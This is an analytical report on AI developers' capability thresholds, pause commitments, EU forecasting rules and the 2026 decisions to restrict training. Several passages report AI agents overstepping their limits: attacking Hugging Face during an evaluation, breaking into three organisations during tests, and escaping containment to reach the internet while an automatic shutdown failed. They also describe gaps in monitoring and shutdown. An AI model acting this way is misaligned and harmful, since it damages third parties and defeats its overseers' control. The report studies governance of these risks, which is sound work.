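Since 2023, AI developers have written triggers of this kind into their safety frameworks. Mengesha and colleagues call them "if-then commitments", in which a company commits to applying a stated safeguard or stopping if a test shows that a model has reached a threshold. Their main attraction is that a company can settle who will do what without predicting when the threshold will be reached. It matters much less whether a model becomes able to attack the electricity grid in 2027 or 2035 if the developer will notice in time and keep its promise.

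### How early a threshold has to trigger

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs special safeguards once it can do 40-hour hacking tasks. The developer tests its models every three months, and the safeguards would take six months to build. In the worst case, its models fall just short of the threshold in one test and cross it the next day. The developer finds out three months later and takes another six months to build the safeguards, by which time its models have had nine months to improve.

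If the dangerous level is $T$, tests are $m$ months apart, safeguards take $L$ months and ability doubles every $d$ months, the developer has to start building safeguards when its models reach

$$\frac{T}{2^{(m+L)/d}}.$$

With a doubling time of four months, that means starting at 8.4 hours instead of 40. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions:

| Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Trigger if ability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
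|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 hours | 12.2 hours |
| 3 months | 6 months | 8.4 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 3 months | None, because they are ready | 23.8 hours | 29.7 hours |

Having the safeguards ready helps much more here than testing twice as often. If a test could also underestimate a model's ability by half, the developer should halve every figure in the table. But a developer that uses an early trigger, such as 8.4 hours, pays for safeguards that its current models don't need and that it may never need if progress stalls.

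Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need at least six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reviews the policy's first year in its log of policy changes. The company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to establish this sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with any confidence. Some tests also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing, so they may have underestimated what it could do.

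Anthropic judged that these lapses carried little risk, and extended the interval between tests to six months so that its staff wouldn't rush. Better tests have some value, but the longer interval also required a larger safety margin, which Anthropic had found it couldn't measure. With a four-month doubling time, models improve 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.7-fold in three.

### Three companies' rules

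Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks with this basic structure, but they promise different things. The comparison uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and the Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind published in September 2025:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered include | Making chemical or biological weapons, and automating AI research | The same, and cyberattacks | The same as OpenAI, and manipulating people |
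| When a model reaches a threshold | Anthropic publishes an assessment of the risk and its safeguards, with no automatic halt | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at the "Critical" level | A review of the safeguards before release, and before some large-scale internal uses |
| If rivals are less careful | A separate appendix covers what Anthropic will do | OpenAI may relax its requirements | The company notes that its precautions work best if others adopt them |
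| Who checks | Outside reviewers, for some reports | An internal advisory group | Internal councils |

OpenAI has the clearest rule for unreleased models. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must make development itself safe, whether or not it plans to sell the model. However, Fortune (2025) reported that under a revised policy, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Before the revision, OpenAI had said it wouldn't release anything above "medium" risk.

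*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from the time, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and the Critical one extremely high. The review also found it unclear how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Less than 17 months later, OpenAI decided that one of its models had reached the Critical level, evidently before it had revised its rules for that level.

The public can't easily compare companies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. The same model might need extra safeguards at one company and not at another, and each company would judge for itself whether the model had crossed its threshold.

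### The European duty to forecast

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but developers must explain their assumptions. The Code also requires a safety margin.

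OpenAI (2026) responded in May by explaining how its practices fit the Code and a similar Californian law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control.

This is the most direct link between forecasts and decisions in any of these rules. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and a 20% chance of reaching it within six months. If it plans only around the one-year date, it may wait six months before starting on safeguards that take six months to build. It would then have a 20% chance of reaching the tier before starting that work, a risk that the single date doesn't show.

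The duty has some weaknesses. Developers choose their own tiers, and one that sets the next tier very high can truthfully say that it is years away. The Code requires developers to publish summaries only where these help to manage the risks, so outsiders may never be able to check the estimates. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. But regulators can compare a developer's estimates with what happened, and so at least see which companies repeatedly misjudge their own models.

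### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to release a model only if the model was far enough below the policy's thresholds or had the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause, and Anthropic would now carry on if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

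Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions. Its main argument was that if one careful developer stopped development, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The race model partly supports this, because a team that becomes more careful on its own can lose to a less careful one. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing "Risk Reports" on its models and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" with detailed safety goals.

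The thresholds had also become harder to apply. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is sensible because the company doesn't have to resolve its uncertainty about the threshold before it writes the report.

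GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was cautiously favourable in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its view, being honest about constraints was better than retaining promises Anthropic wouldn't keep. But it noted that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

The more basic objection is that Anthropic changed the rule as it was becoming relevant. A company commits in advance because it expects to be under pressure later, when stopping will be expensive and competitors will be close. Everyone could foresee in 2023 that other companies might not stop. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so the promise was never strictly binding, but a company's reputation suffers somewhat when it withdraws a promise, and much less when it is merely free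 to pause and doesn't. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is true of any company.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some changes were improvements, such as giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Lindblom would probably have liked these small, frequent corrections, but they make it hard for outsiders to know what the company has promised at any given time.

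### What made the companies stop

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted, paused or delayed their work at least ten times. In the table, "threshold" means that a company acted because a model had reached, or might have reached, a level named in its framework. "Test" means that a worrying test result prompted the decision without any announced threshold, and "incident" means that something had gone wrong. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and software rewards it for succeeding.

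| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What prompted it | Kind | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic held back Mythos | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws | Test | About four months |
| July | OpenAI stopped advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Incident | Lifted in stages |
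| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | The attack, and early evidence about its model Astra | Incident and threshold | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Incident and threshold | Until 28 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI tightened security and monitoring for Astra and paused work that fell short | It couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks | Threshold | Until each project met the new standard |
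| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Incident | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but kept its full cyber abilities for a small group | It decided that Astra was at the Critical level | Threshold | No end date |
| 20 September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | Incident | 11 days |
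| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Test | No end date |
| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | It wanted better security and alignment first | None of these | At least six weeks |

Incidents prompted half of these decisions, wholly or in part. That proportion means little, because three rows stem from a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face. But incidents led to most of the decisions that stopped training already under way, while the thresholds mainly changed the conditions under which OpenAI could continue.

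The decisions about Astra are the best evidence that a threshold can work. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It published this on 7 August, the morning after reaching that conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI acted before it was certain and before anyone had reported harm from the model.

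OpenAI also acted less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so it might have taken some of these measures even without the threshold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) helps to separate the effects of the attack and the threshold. After the attack, the company required closer monitoring of training and evaluations that involved tools. After the 7 August decision, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The threshold probably led to at least that extension.

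### What the thresholds missed

OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has placed at the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a different, unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI hadn't placed that model at the Critical level. The attack happened during an evaluation, before any release, but the framework's rules for development didn't apply because they cover only Critical models.

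Anthropic's three break-ins also happened during tests, which the company had set up wrongly. In their frameworks, developers treated testing as the way to discover danger and gave much less thought to the harm that tests themselves could cause. OpenAI, for example, says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs, and didn't cover every run that used tools. It was partly wrong about where the first serious accident would happen.

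OpenAI then built much stronger safeguards. Its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore keep running for an hour after detection, which is a long time because it can act in seconds.

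In September a second model got out of its restricted environment and reached the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the Hugging Face incident hadn't been enough. The automatic shutdown also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the monitoring did detect the model's behaviour, and nobody reported damage on the scale of July's.

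OpenAI resumed work on 1 October and described its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control system breaks down, the most advanced models also stop. This improves on a shutdown that had failed two months before, but OpenAI still concedes that it can't guarantee its barriers will hold against more capable models.

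Most of the incidents outsiders know about are ones that companies chose to describe. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control. He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and some of the 80 incidents may be trivial, but if even a tenth were serious, the table above would leave out several.

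### Measuring AI's share of AI research

The next thresholds will probably depend on how much AI research AI systems do themselves. Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August, using its own models as the raters. In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed someone to intervene.

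A share like 26% depends heavily on how a company counts. If AI leads 60 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 40 tasks of ten hours each, AI leads 60% of the tasks but only 13% of the work ($60/460$ hours). A company could truthfully report either figure, and might choose the higher one to impress investors or the lower one to stay under a regulator's limit. METR's trial with programmers showed that people also misjudge how much AI helps them even when they have no reason to mislead anyone.

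Anthropic's own threshold is about something else. In April it clarified that it meant AI doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and not AI doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large. If a fraction $f$ of the time needed for progress is research work and AI makes that work $s$ times faster, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Suppose research work takes half the time and waiting for computers to finish experiments takes the other half. Doubling the speed of the research work then makes progress only 1.33 times as fast. Even if AI did the research work instantly, progress would only double. A company could therefore report that AI led nearly all of its research and still honestly deny that it had crossed the threshold. Whether it was right would depend on $f$, which outsiders can't observe.

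The two measures are still useful for tracking trends, provided the companies don't change their methods. Small rating errors can't explain an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months.

### The calls to slow down

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that he had strongly suspected for years that AI would soon change everything, but couldn't tell what form the risks would take. He thought laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, so Anthropic supported laws requiring companies to disclose what they were doing. By June 2026 he wanted compulsory testing and a government power to block releases, but he advised against regulating ahead of the dangers then emerging.

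Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of AI agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

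He proposed steps short of a halt. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agree on common standards and limits with help from democratic governments, and those governments would try to reach an understanding with China. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask how the extra time would be used, but companies could also have used those years to secure their testing environments.

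The 1,224 employees who asked for ways to slow development had made a related case, and Amodei linked to their campaign. They had less to gain than their employers, since a slowdown wouldn't obviously make any one of them more powerful, but signing a letter also required little of them.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under its most original proposal, a developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). A regulator could extend the wait. He also wants regulators to stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

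The speed limit would help most if AI learned to build AI so quickly that forecasts became useless. However fast that happened, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, so governments would know their minimum lead time. The rule would work only if someone could define "much more capable" and distinguish safety work from other research, which often uses the same methods.

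Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. That would permit up to 26 generations a year, so it limits very little, though it may teach the company how to run a longer one. The company also delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety work. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

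The six-week delay is the only decision in the table that a company says it made without being prompted by an incident. But Amodei had written in September that every developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, so the delay may owe a lot to OpenAI's incident even if none of Anthropic's own prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

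Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The blogger thinks this makes the delay old news, but accepts that it also makes the claim more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. The company's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors weren't very worried about the delay. The rise doesn't show that they liked it, because an index was adding the shares that day, which forces some funds to buy. By the earlier test, that actions which hurt a company reveal more about its leaders than speeches do, the delay is only weak evidence until someone can show how much it hurt Anthropic.

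### Letting outsiders in

Amodei's outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts. In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.

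In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that they get less access than Altman promised. OpenAI can ask the evaluators to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish a finding based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. These rules leave OpenAI with a lot of control, but the evaluators are free to say when it has refused, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

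OpenAI made a proposal of its own on the same day as Amodei's second essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from a Greek technology site, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before each step past a set level. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words (or parts of words) that actually came next, its perplexity is

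$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity usually improves smoothly as developers add computing power, so a company can often predict it before training, which would suit a threshold that has to trigger early. But nobody knows which perplexity makes a model dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values can't easily be compared between companies, and that they don't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. Altman and Brockman also leave open who would enforce the limits.

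Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. In September he suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The record of 2026 partly supports him, because companies made each decision in the table acting alone, without a law or agreement requiring it. OpenAI complains that a company in this position puts itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether its rivals are being as careful. The table also can't include launches and training runs that a more cautious company would have stopped, because nobody announces those.
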